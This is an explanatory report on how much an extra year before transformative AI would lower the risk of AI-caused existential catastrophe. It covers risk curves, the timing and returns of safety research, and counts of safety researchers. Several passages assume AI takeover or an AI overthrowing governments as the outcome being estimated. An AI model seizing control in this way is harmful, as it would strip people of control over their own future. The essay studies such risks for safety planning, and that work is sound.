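# Estimating the safety value of an extra year before transformative AI

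## What it means to put a value on an extra year

The safety value of an extra year is how much the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe falls, in percentage points, if transformative AI arrives one year later than it otherwise would. If the risk is 30% with arrival in 2029 and 28% with arrival in 2030, the extra year is worth two percentage points. Anyone who argues about a pause in AI development, or about how fast a company should train its next model, relies on such a number, whether or not they state it. McAleese (2022) posed an early version of the question in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asking how the total existential risk facing humanity changes with the date artificial superintelligence arrives.

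### The terms

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, built its AI funding around the term and found that most people who encountered it imagined far too small a change. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The charts show a far larger change after the industrial revolution than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

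That comparison gives a scale but no threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares existing definitions and finds it far from obvious what it would mean for a particular advance, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, to bring about change of that size. Forecasters mostly predict when something narrower will arrive, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which outperforms the best of them. These milestones could fall a year or more apart, so the choice between them could move the expected date by at least as much as the single year being valued.

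A *timeline* is the time from now until transformative AI arrives.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives this definition alongside older ones by Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. It would also be an existential catastrophe if an oppressive regime used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, or if a war left survivors at subsistence level and technological civilisation never returned. Greaves also points out that an AI takeover need not be a catastrophe in this sense, if what replaces humanity goes on to create large numbers of good lives. Many forecasters estimate the probability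 of "AI takeover" instead, which overlaps with existential catastrophe but is not the same event.

### Risk as a function of the arrival date

Let R(T) stand for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if transformative AI arrives T years from now. The safety value of the next year is then

V(T) = R(T) − R(T+1).

Nobody has measured R, and every value given for it is a judgement, because transformative AI arrives only once and there are no past arrivals to count.

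People often confuse the level of risk, R(T), with the fall in risk from one more year, V(T), and with the way that fall changes as the timeline lengthens, which is the difference between V(T) and V(T+1). Most public statements about AI risk concern only the level. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Two people could accept that figure and still disagree about whether a year's delay would lower the risk by ten percentage points or not at all, since one of them might think the problem is either easy or hopeless and twelve months will not change which.

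Three invented risk curves show how little one can infer about the value of an extra year from the level of risk. All three start at 40% if transformative AI arrives in two years and end at 14% if it arrives in fifteen.

| Arrival, years from now | Steady | Front-loaded | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 38% | 32% | 40% |
| 4 | 36% | 26% | 40% |
| 6 | 32% | 19% | 40% |
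| 8 | 28% | 16% | 39% |
| 10 | 24% | 14% | 37% |
| 12 | 20% | 14% | 32% |
| 14 | 16% | 14% | 22% |
| 15 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

If transformative AI is due in two years, one more year is worth two points on the steady curve, eight on the front-loaded curve and nothing on the back-loaded one. If it is due in fourteen years, the extra year is still worth two points on the steady curve, but nothing on the front-loaded curve and eight on the back-loaded one. A forecaster therefore needs to know the shape of the curve, as well as its endpoints, to estimate what an extra year is worth.

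Each shape has a plausible explanation. Risk might fall fast and then flatten if a few easy precautions bring most of the benefit and the remaining risk is hard to reduce. It might stay flat and then drop if safety research needs a decade of groundwork before it can protect anyone. A steady fall requires the gains from each year's work to stay about the same size, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose instead that a year of work always removes the same fraction of the remaining AI risk, called the *rate of safety progress* below. At a rate of 10%, a risk of 40% falls by 4 percentage points in the first year and 3.6 in the second, so even at a constant rate, each extra year removes fewer points than the last.

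T records only when transformative AI arrives, so the curves don't show when during the wait the extra year was added. Suppose arrival slips from 2040 to 2041. That could happen because a chip shortage slowed everyone down in 2028, or because companies held back a nearly finished system in 2040. The first delay adds an *early year*, while the decisive systems are still far off, and the second adds a *late year*, when they exist or nearly exist. A late year lets researchers experiment on those systems, while an early year gives them more time to build on what they find. The risk may well differ, even though the arrival date is the same. "Late" here means close to arrival, not far in the future, so if arrival is only two years off, almost any year added now is a late one.

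Forecasters have tried to estimate R. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022), collects forecasts of the risk by period of arrival. In late 2025 the displayed figures were 50% for arrival in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. These may not be the site's aggregated community forecast, so they are more useful for showing how risk might change with arrival date than as authoritative estimates. Between the midpoints of those periods, the risk falls by about 2.9 percentage points a year, then by 0.8, then by 0.03, so the decline is much steeper for early arrival dates.

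But even if every figure were right, the 2.9 points would reflect more than the effect of an extra year, because the forecast compares worlds that differ in more than the date AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note that compares the full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, describes one such difference. If each improvement in AI is harder and more expensive to get, AI arrives later, and it also improves more slowly once it can do its own research. Slower improvement gives institutions longer to react. Some of the lower risk in the later worlds therefore comes from AI being harder to improve, which a government would not change by delaying AI for a year.

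The distortion can also run the other way. Present systems learn a good deal about human values from human text, which may make them unusually easy to align. If transformative AI arrives later, the decisive systems are more likely to come from some other method that lacks this advantage. V(T) describes one world in which only the date changes, so estimating it from a table of conditional forecasts requires an argument about what else differs between early and late arrival. Forethought does conclude that overall takeover risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines. It distinguishes this from the amount of risk a given group could remove by working on the problem, which may be smaller on a long timeline because there is less risk left to remove and more people are already working on it.

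A percentage point of risk also measures only how likely the world is to escape catastrophe, not how good the surviving world is. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Forethought put the value of a future without AI takeover about 30–50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, chiefly because very early automation makes it more likely that a few people seize control. On those numbers, removing a point of risk in the 2035 world is worth up to 1.5 times as much as removing one in the 2027 world. The two estimators add that they could have reached the opposite order on a different day, so their figures are a reason to remember the omission but hardly a basis for correcting it. R(T) also leaves out catastrophes that AI does not cause, such as a nuclear war during the extra year.

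### Choices that move the date

Pauses and chip controls are meant to change when transformative AI arrives, but many other choices change it as a side effect. For example, a company might publish a training method, a government might subsidise data centres, or a safety team might make a model more useful and so more profitable. How much risk each of these adds depends on the curve relating risk to arrival date.

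Suppose transformative AI is due in three years, and a laboratory can run a project that cuts the risk by one percentage point but makes AI arrive three months sooner. On the steady curve, losing those three months adds about half a point of risk, so the project is worth doing. On the front-loaded curve, it adds about two points, so the laboratory should not go ahead. On the back-loaded curve, it adds no risk. People may therefore disagree about the project because they assume different curves, even if they agree about what it achieves and how dangerous AI is.

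Because the curve bends, losing a year also changes the risk by a different amount than gaining one. If arrival is due in three years on the front-loaded curve, losing a year raises the risk by eight points, while gaining one lowers it by six. If arrival is due in fourteen years on the back-loaded curve, losing a year raises the risk by six points, while gaining one lowers it by eight. How much an unexpectedly short timeline should alarm people therefore depends on whether later years are worth more or less than earlier ones.

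Some people in the field think that building AI sooner can make its arrival safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that many at the company favoured short timelines with a slow takeoff (the progression from the first AGI to much more powerful systems). This was partly because an earlier start leaves less overhang, meaning unused computing power or algorithms that would allow a sudden jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it can make sense to give up months now in exchange for months then.

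### Where timelines stand in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AIs. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

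Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mostly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they derived a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI, a pace that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance for that month. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. Much of this depends on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

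Others have similar timelines. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of the interview in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

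Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026) reports this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. They disagree mostly about the "software-only singularity", in which AIs working with a fixed pool of chips keep finding more efficient ways to do AI research, and the feedback loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that this will happen and gives it perhaps 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

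Erdil's forecast has a median fourteen years away but includes a real chance of upheaval in the next three. Anyone with a spread like that has to average the value of an extra year across the possible arrival dates. If half the weight is on arrival in two years and half on arrival in fourteen, an extra year is worth two points on the steady curve and four on both the front-loaded and back-loaded curves. All of the benefit comes from the short timeline on the front-loaded curve and from the long timeline on the back-loaded one.

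An extra year also lengthens a two-year wait for transformative AI by 50%, but a fourteen-year wait by only about 7%. This difference matters a great deal under logarithmic returns, the assumption that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

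## How the returns to safety work change with time

An extra year lowers AI risk mainly through what people do with it, so its value depends on how much safety work they do that year and how much good each piece of work does. Both change as a field ages. A researcher who joins a group of ten probably makes more difference than one who joins a group of a thousand, but a thousand researchers also do a hundred times as much work in a year as ten do.

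### When an hour of work is worth most

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to do safety work late and four reasons to do it early.

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, which means that the further off a danger is, the less anyone can tell about its form or what would help against it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the biggest danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She made no mistake given what she knew, but the same work would have achieved more later, when she would also have had better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done nearer the time.

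*Course setting*, or working out where the effort should be heading, is worth more early because a correction improves all the work that follows. The same goes for *self-improvement*, such as taking a degree or making an organisation less likely to collapse. *Growth* can multiply early effort the most. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and recruitment can compound faster than that until the people most likely to join have joined. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work, but warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.

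The last reason to start early is *serial depth*, the number of research steps that must be done one after another. Adding people cannot speed up these steps, just as extra builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least certain about this reason. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and starting early also raises the chance of working on the wrong problem.

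Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. Early research could still be worthwhile if it helped people choose a direction, or gave the subject enough academic standing to attract others. This advice depended on when he expected the risk to arrive. In a survey of 174 experts, the median year for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among a subgroup of leading AI researchers it was 2050, so he placed most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. If the risk is three years away, a recruitment drive has little time to produce results, and the systems researchers can study now may well be the ones that pose the risk. Ord guessed the two multipliers, a tenth and a hundred, rather than calculating them.

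For someone valuing a delay, nearsightedness is a reason to prefer a late year, and growth is a reason to prefer an early one.

### Why effort counts in doublings

If every hour of research removed the same amount of risk, a growing field would reduce risk more each year than the year before. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people should expect extra effort to achieve much less than this on one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is not such a problem because, although it would be hard, someone could work out roughly what it would cost.

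Suppose a problem has difficulty D, meaning that people solve it after D researcher-years of work and get nothing before then. Someone with no idea of the scale of D should think it about as likely to lie between 100 and 200 as between 1,000 and 2,000. Under this assumption of logarithmic returns, going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds about the same chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work.

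If D lies somewhere between x and y, with equal probability for each doubling in between, the chance that a total effort of z solves the problem is

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

One more unit of work adds 1/(z · ln(y/x)) to the chance of success, so its value is inversely proportional to z, the work already done. Cotton-Barratt reached a similar result using a different method. He started from complete ignorance of the scale, updated on the failures so far, and got a chance of success of α/z per extra unit, where α is a constant describing how hard such problems tend to be.

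He offered the even spread as a rough approximation and suggested that we are ignorant enough to use it if no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than about 30% of the probability. A tenfold range contains about 3.3 doublings, so this test allows a gain of at most about nine percentage points per doubling. The worked example below uses five points, which spreads the probability evenly over twenty doublings of difficulty, or a factor of about a million.

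If researchers would recognise a solution but have not found one, they can rule out the lower difficulties, and the chance of success from the next unit rises to 1/(z · ln(y/z)). This adjustment probably matters less for AI safety than for the Goldbach conjecture, because people may not know whether their safety methods work until the decisive systems exist.

Cotton-Barratt then considered whole research fields, which contain many separate problems. He expected returns in a field to be logarithmic in hindsight as well as in advance. All the benefit of work on a single problem comes when it is solved, but researchers in a field solve the easier problems first and keep making progress on the rest, more and more slowly.

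### Preparing for early or late arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this assumption to ask how researchers should divide their effort between a scenario where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") and one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later"). If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on its safety by then, so each extra unit of work should count for more.

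He built one model of the direct value of work and another of its effect on the growth of the field. In the direct-work model, today's work has no influence on how much other people do. The value of a unit aimed at the soon scenario, relative to one aimed at the later scenario, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, given nearsightedness, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need the answer.

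In the growth model, work attracts more work. Someone who adds 1% to everything done so far leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so only the probabilities and the work to date, h, matter:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

Researchers at the institute supplied the inputs, eight of them for the probabilities and five for each of the others.

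| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by arrival, later relative to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work to date, later relative to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

With the median estimates, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the soon scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so if we count only growth effects, work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

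The 3.3 is unreliable because its inputs are so uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that researchers should probably pay more attention to early arrival than they did. He suspected that embarrassment was holding them back, since someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% possibility will very likely end up looking foolish. He also warned that the result depended heavily on the logarithmic assumption.

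The probabilities have changed since then. With the other medians unchanged, the soon scenario comes out ahead under the growth model once it is at least a third as likely as the later one. At equal odds, the ratio in its favour is 15 to 1 under the direct-work model and 3 to 1 under the growth model. Forethought revisited the question in 2026 with newer dates and found a similar split between direct work and growth. It concluded that efforts to reduce the risk of AI takeover have the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years. People who can start research immediately have the most leverage at the short end of that range, while funders have the most at the long end because new organisations and researchers take time to absorb money.

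All these ratios compare units of work, not years. A researcher with one more month to spend can use them to decide which scenario to prepare for. They don't measure how much safer the world would be if AI came a year later, because a year contains as many units of work as the field can supply. A month's work is worth so much on a short timeline partly because there are so few months, so its high value doesn't mean that a short timeline is harmless.

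### From units of work to years

The same assumption does give a value for a year, once one knows how total effort grows. Let E(T) be all the safety work that people have done after T years of effort, and let each doubling of E add b percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If AI arrives after T+1 years of effort instead of T, the gain is

b × log₂(E(T+1)/E(T)).

When the same number of people work every year, E is proportional to T, and the gain from an extra year shrinks in proportion to ln((T+1)/T). The second year doubles E, but the sixteenth increases it by only a fifteenth.

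When total effort grows at a steady rate g, the ratio E(T+1)/E(T) is always 1+g, so the gain is b × log₂(1+g) regardless of T. Each year adds more work than the last, but each unit of that work is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose each doubling is worth five points. With constant effort, the second year adds five points and the sixteenth adds about 0.5. With 25% growth, a year adds 1.6 points, and with 40% growth it adds 2.4, whether it is the sixteenth or the sixtieth. At nine points per doubling, the maximum under Cotton-Barratt's test, the three figures for the sixteenth year become 0.8, 2.9 and 4.4.

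If the number of safety researchers stays fixed, each later year should be worth less than the one before, as on the front-loaded risk curve. If the number grows steadily, the value of a year should follow something close to the steady curve. Under logarithmic returns, the value rises only if growth speeds up. For example, if the growth rate went from 25% to 40%, a year would be worth 50% more.

### When growth stops or old work goes stale

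No field can grow at 25% a year for long, since after thirty years it would be about 800 times its original size. Suppose growth stops and the number of researchers stays level. After growth of 25% a year, all the work done so far equals about five years of work at the field's present size. The next year adds a fifth to the total, the year after that a sixth, and so on. By the tenth year without growth, the value of a year has fallen from 1.6 points to 0.5. After growth of 40% a year, past work equals only three and a half years at the present size, so the value falls more steeply.

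Old work can also lose its relevance. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast philanthropists should spend on AI risk, and includes a rate at which the stock of research decays. To set that rate, Cook and Corlouer asked how much research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. That means losing roughly 4–15% a year over 28 years. Their central estimate was lower, at 3%, partly because they divided by 38 years instead of 28, and their 90% interval was 1–20%. Cook, who supplied the estimates, says some of them took as little as five minutes.

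Ord's guess about premature research implies a similar range. A tenfold loss of value over 25 to 35 years is a loss of 6–9% a year, although Ord's tenfold also includes a different kind of waste, from work that other people would have done anyway.

The table gives the points gained from one more year at five points per doubling, for three rates of decay.

| Extra year | No decay | 3% a year | 20% a year |
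|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth year of constant effort | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Any year of steady 25% growth | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| First level year after 25% growth | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Tenth level year after 25% growth | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With constant effort and 20% decay, the stock of useful research levels off at five years' worth, and each new year's work then only replaces what is lost. With steady growth, decay doesn't change the value of an extra year, because the useful stock still grows by 25%, though from a lower level. Researchers in a fast-growing field could therefore be losing a fifth of their knowledge every year and see little sign of it until recruitment slowed.

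Some safety work may not decay in value. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a case in which each unit of expertise that people build now is worth ten times as much once AI does much of the research. On that view, early work that makes people better at directing AI becomes more valuable as transformative AI approaches.

### Known thresholds and long odds

Returns to safety work are logarithmic when researchers don't know how much work a problem requires, so learning more about that amount can change the shape of the returns. Suppose researchers learned that making transformative AI safe takes between 8,000 and 12,000 researcher-years, and that they had done 1,000. At 25% annual growth, they would reach 8,000 after about nine years and 12,000 after about eleven. An extra year would not improve the chance of success if AI were due in five years, but would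 raise it by more than fifty percentage points if AI were due in ten. Adding the known range to the same model of difficulty therefore produces an extreme version of the back-loaded curve.

Partial knowledge of a task's difficulty changes the returns curve less. Cotton-Barratt considers a task with a predictable, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work and another part of unknown difficulty. Nobody can finish with less than 1,000 units, so the first years yield nothing. He also considers a task that people could certainly complete by a slow method that takes 100,000 units, but hope to complete faster. Returns are then roughly logarithmic until total effort approaches 100,000 units, where the chance of success jumps.

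Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions the even spread for another reason. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is an invented dialogue about a company that builds trading drones. In it, a security expert says that effort often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. The expert puts the odds against the company at a million to one. Good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. For a project that starts with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

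In the worked example, a gain of five percentage points per doubling at even odds means that each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 1.2. With that multiplier, a year of 25% growth adds 1.6 percentage points to a 50% chance of success. It adds 0.3 points at 95%, where little risk remains to remove, and less than 0.1 at 1%. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree that an extra year hardly matters, while someone who thinks the odds are about even believes it matters a lot.

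More time can still help, even on the pessimist's view. On the same figures, about seventy more years of 25% growth would raise a 1% chance to 50%, and the later years would be worth far more than the first. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask for a one-year delay but a strong reason to ask for a very long one. Cook and Corlouer, who also use an S-shaped curve, found that a funder with little money sometimes does best by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

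### Work that more people cannot speed up

Everything so far treats researcher-years as interchangeable, so that a hundred people working for one year achieve as much as ten people working for ten years. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, rejects this assumption in *a note about differential technological development* (2022). He argues against researchers speeding up AI a little in order to speed up alignment more.

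In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years is "a death sentence", even if the project that brought AGI closer also completes all 900 researcher-years of parallel work. By the same arithmetic, an extra year gives the 25-year pieces just enough time if AGI is due in 24 years, but has no value if it is due in ten.

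Soares uses the history of mathematics and physics to argue that alignment may need a long series of steps that can't be done in parallel. Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have required one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation must learn before it can recognize their flaws. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, no matter how many talented people join the field, and Soares regards even 25 years as fast.

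That is more than ten times the couple of years that Ord found in business. Neither figure comes from alignment research, and the historical cases are among the deepest theoretical advances, so they probably overstate the time an ordinary research problem needs. The replies to Soares's post mostly dispute whether alignment is an ordinary problem. One points out that all the examples are theoretical and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as rapid wartime progress shows. The response to this was that engineers can work in parallel once someone has specified the problem, and that nobody yet knows how to align a powerful AI even in principle.

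Another reply is that a "craft" of alignment might be enough: practical methods that work for present and near-future systems without a full theory. People could use AI aligned this way to improve the methods before building anything more capable. The 25-year theory could then come after the first transformative systems, and the length of its serial chain would matter much less for the value of a year now. This plan works only if the methods for aligning each new system are ready before it is built, which probably requires developers to agree not to build AI they cannot yet align.

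Serial depth changes the value of an extra year even for someone who has no idea how long the chain is. Suppose the chain could take anywhere from 5 to 80 years, with equal probability for each doubling, and nothing else prevents success. That range contains four doublings, so each adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The sixth year of work adds 6.6 points and the sixteenth adds 2.3. These values decline as they do under constant effort, and recruitment makes no difference, because only the number of years counts. But they can still be large, since people are less uncertain about the number of years needed than about the number of researcher-years.

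A participant in the same discussion gave a much lower figure for the value of lengthening the time between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. Each doubling of that interval seemed worth about 0.5–1% of the value of the future, so extending it from four years to five would gain 0.2–0.3%. Someone else expected the interval to be negative, with superintelligence arriving before anyone understands what it consists of.

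Most research presumably lies between the two extremes, so extra people help, but less than proportionally. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research spending raises that year's progress by only 23%. If so, 25% growth in spending raises yearly progress by only 7%. The sixteenth year would then be worth about 0.75 points instead of 1.6, and the value of later years would gradually fall towards 0.5. Whether growth keeps later years as valuable as earlier ones therefore depends on both the number of researchers and how well they add to one another's work.

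Some serial steps also cannot start until the right systems exist. One reply to Soares gives an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. People can make little sense of the filters in small networks trained on handwritten digits, but they can mostly interpret those in larger networks trained on photographs. An early year doesn't help with such a step unless it brings forward a system worth studying, but all of a late year can go toward it. Soares expects at most a handful of late years, after rudimentary AGI exists, which is too few for even one of the 25-year pieces.

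## How fast the safety workforce and its funding grow

Whether later years keep their value depends on how fast total safety effort grows. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimates that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one person's full-time work for a year) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that these had grown to about 600 and 500 by September 2025.

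### Why the growth rates disagree

For the later count, McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He calls each final number "an intuitive guess". He then fitted curves to the data for 2010 to 2025, which gave annual growth of 21% for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations and about 30% for non-technical organisations and staff.

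His two totals, 400 people and then 1,100 three years later, imply faster growth of 40% a year. The technical field doubled, which is 26% a year, and the non-technical field grew fivefold, which is 71% a year.

Much of that fivefold growth is probably not real, because the second list is longer and broader than the first. Of the 489 people in the published non-technical table, 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when the whole non-technical field supposedly had 100 people. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for example, went from about 4 people to 25. A researcher there thinks perhaps a quarter of them work specifically on transformative AI.

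But another difference between the lists lowers the estimated growth rate. The 2022 technical count included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, academics and trainees, while the 2025 list includes almost none. Without them, the technical field grew from about 220 to 604, or 40% a year instead of 26%. However, 40% is too high, because the 2025 list counts some of those academics under the names of their research groups.

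The fitted curves have a different problem. McAleese assumed that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so the model counts 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One commenter remembered at most 30 people in the entire field in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growth to 604 averages 28% a year starting from 50 people and 35% starting from 30.

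The 30% annual growth estimate for non-technical work is especially weak. The only non-technical staff on the published list for 2010 are ten people at DeepMind, and growth from 10 to 500 over fifteen years averages 30% a year. DeepMind was in its first year in 2010 and is unlikely to have had ten people working on AI governance.

The same assumption also inflates the starting point for recent growth. Counting each organisation that existed in 2022 at its 2025 size gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022 instead of 300. The table compares the annual growth rates from each way of using the data.

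| Basis | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals from the 2022 and 2025 counts | 26% | 71% | 40% |
| 2025 list since 2022, each organisation at its present size | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| McAleese's fits, 2010–2025 | 21% | 30% | – |

The 17% leaves out all hiring by organisations that already existed in 2022. The 40% treats organisations that McAleese had overlooked or excluded as if they were new. For the organisations he covers, actual growth was probably between the two. His 2022 model, which assumed that each organisation's staff grew in a straight line from zero, gave a growth rate of 28% a year for technical researchers. It predicted 484 for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he counted.

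Three government bodies account for nearly a third of the jobs at organisations that opened after 2022: the UK AI Security Institute with 75, the European AI Office with 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with 10. This part of the growth may not continue at the same rate, because a government opens its first institute only once.

### People missing from the lists

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for past years, as if earlier counts had missed people. The commenter suggested that if this pattern continued, the real 2025 total would be 50–100% above his count, or roughly 1,650–2,200. McAleese replied that some of the increase came from assuming a constant size for each organisation. That part of the increase isn't evidence of missed people, so the revisions alone support a smaller undercount than the commenter suggested.

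The evidence of an undercount is better for the large AI companies. McAleese estimates a total of 105 people there: 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus ten governance staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He inferred the technical numbers partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and acknowledges that they may be too low.

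Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the column's figures as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the safety staff are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI.

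If all 373 do technical work, replacing McAleese's 85 with them raises his technical total to about 890, nearly 50% more than he counted. But Mentat points out that the 373 comes without a definition of safety work. Someone who stops a chatbot from giving harmful medical advice might be on Olson's list but not on McAleese's. The difference between 105 and 373 therefore doesn't measure how many people the companies hired in six months.

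Reorganisations make it even harder to track the companies' safety staff. According to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024, then disbanded it in February 2026 and moved its six members into research and product teams. A count based on team membership would show six fewer safety staff, even if all six still work on safety. OpenAI later put its safety teams under a vice president for "research and safety". Combining the two functions also makes it hard to separate the company's spending on safety from its spending on models.

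Many other people do safety research at universities or companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. A language model classified 101 papers accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences as AI safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count had already reached 999 before the last of the three conferences took place. Only about 16% of the 2026 papers had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine safety papers in 2019. McAleese's method misses most of this growth. But some of the growth may contribute little to reducing existential risk, because the classification includes any paper on topics such as interpretability or resistance to jailbreaks, even if it has little to do with catastrophe.

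Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, so in published research, at least, safety has grown faster than the rest. This is some reason to doubt the complaint that safety research is falling behind research on making AI more capable. A commenter on the 2025 count estimated that capabilities research grows by 30–40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 and a doubling of machine-learning papers every two years.

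Inside the companies, the comparison looks worse for safety. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) says frontier AI companies grow two- to threefold a year. But total headcount overstates the growth in research, because sales makes up a growing share of hiring. According to Epoch AI, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

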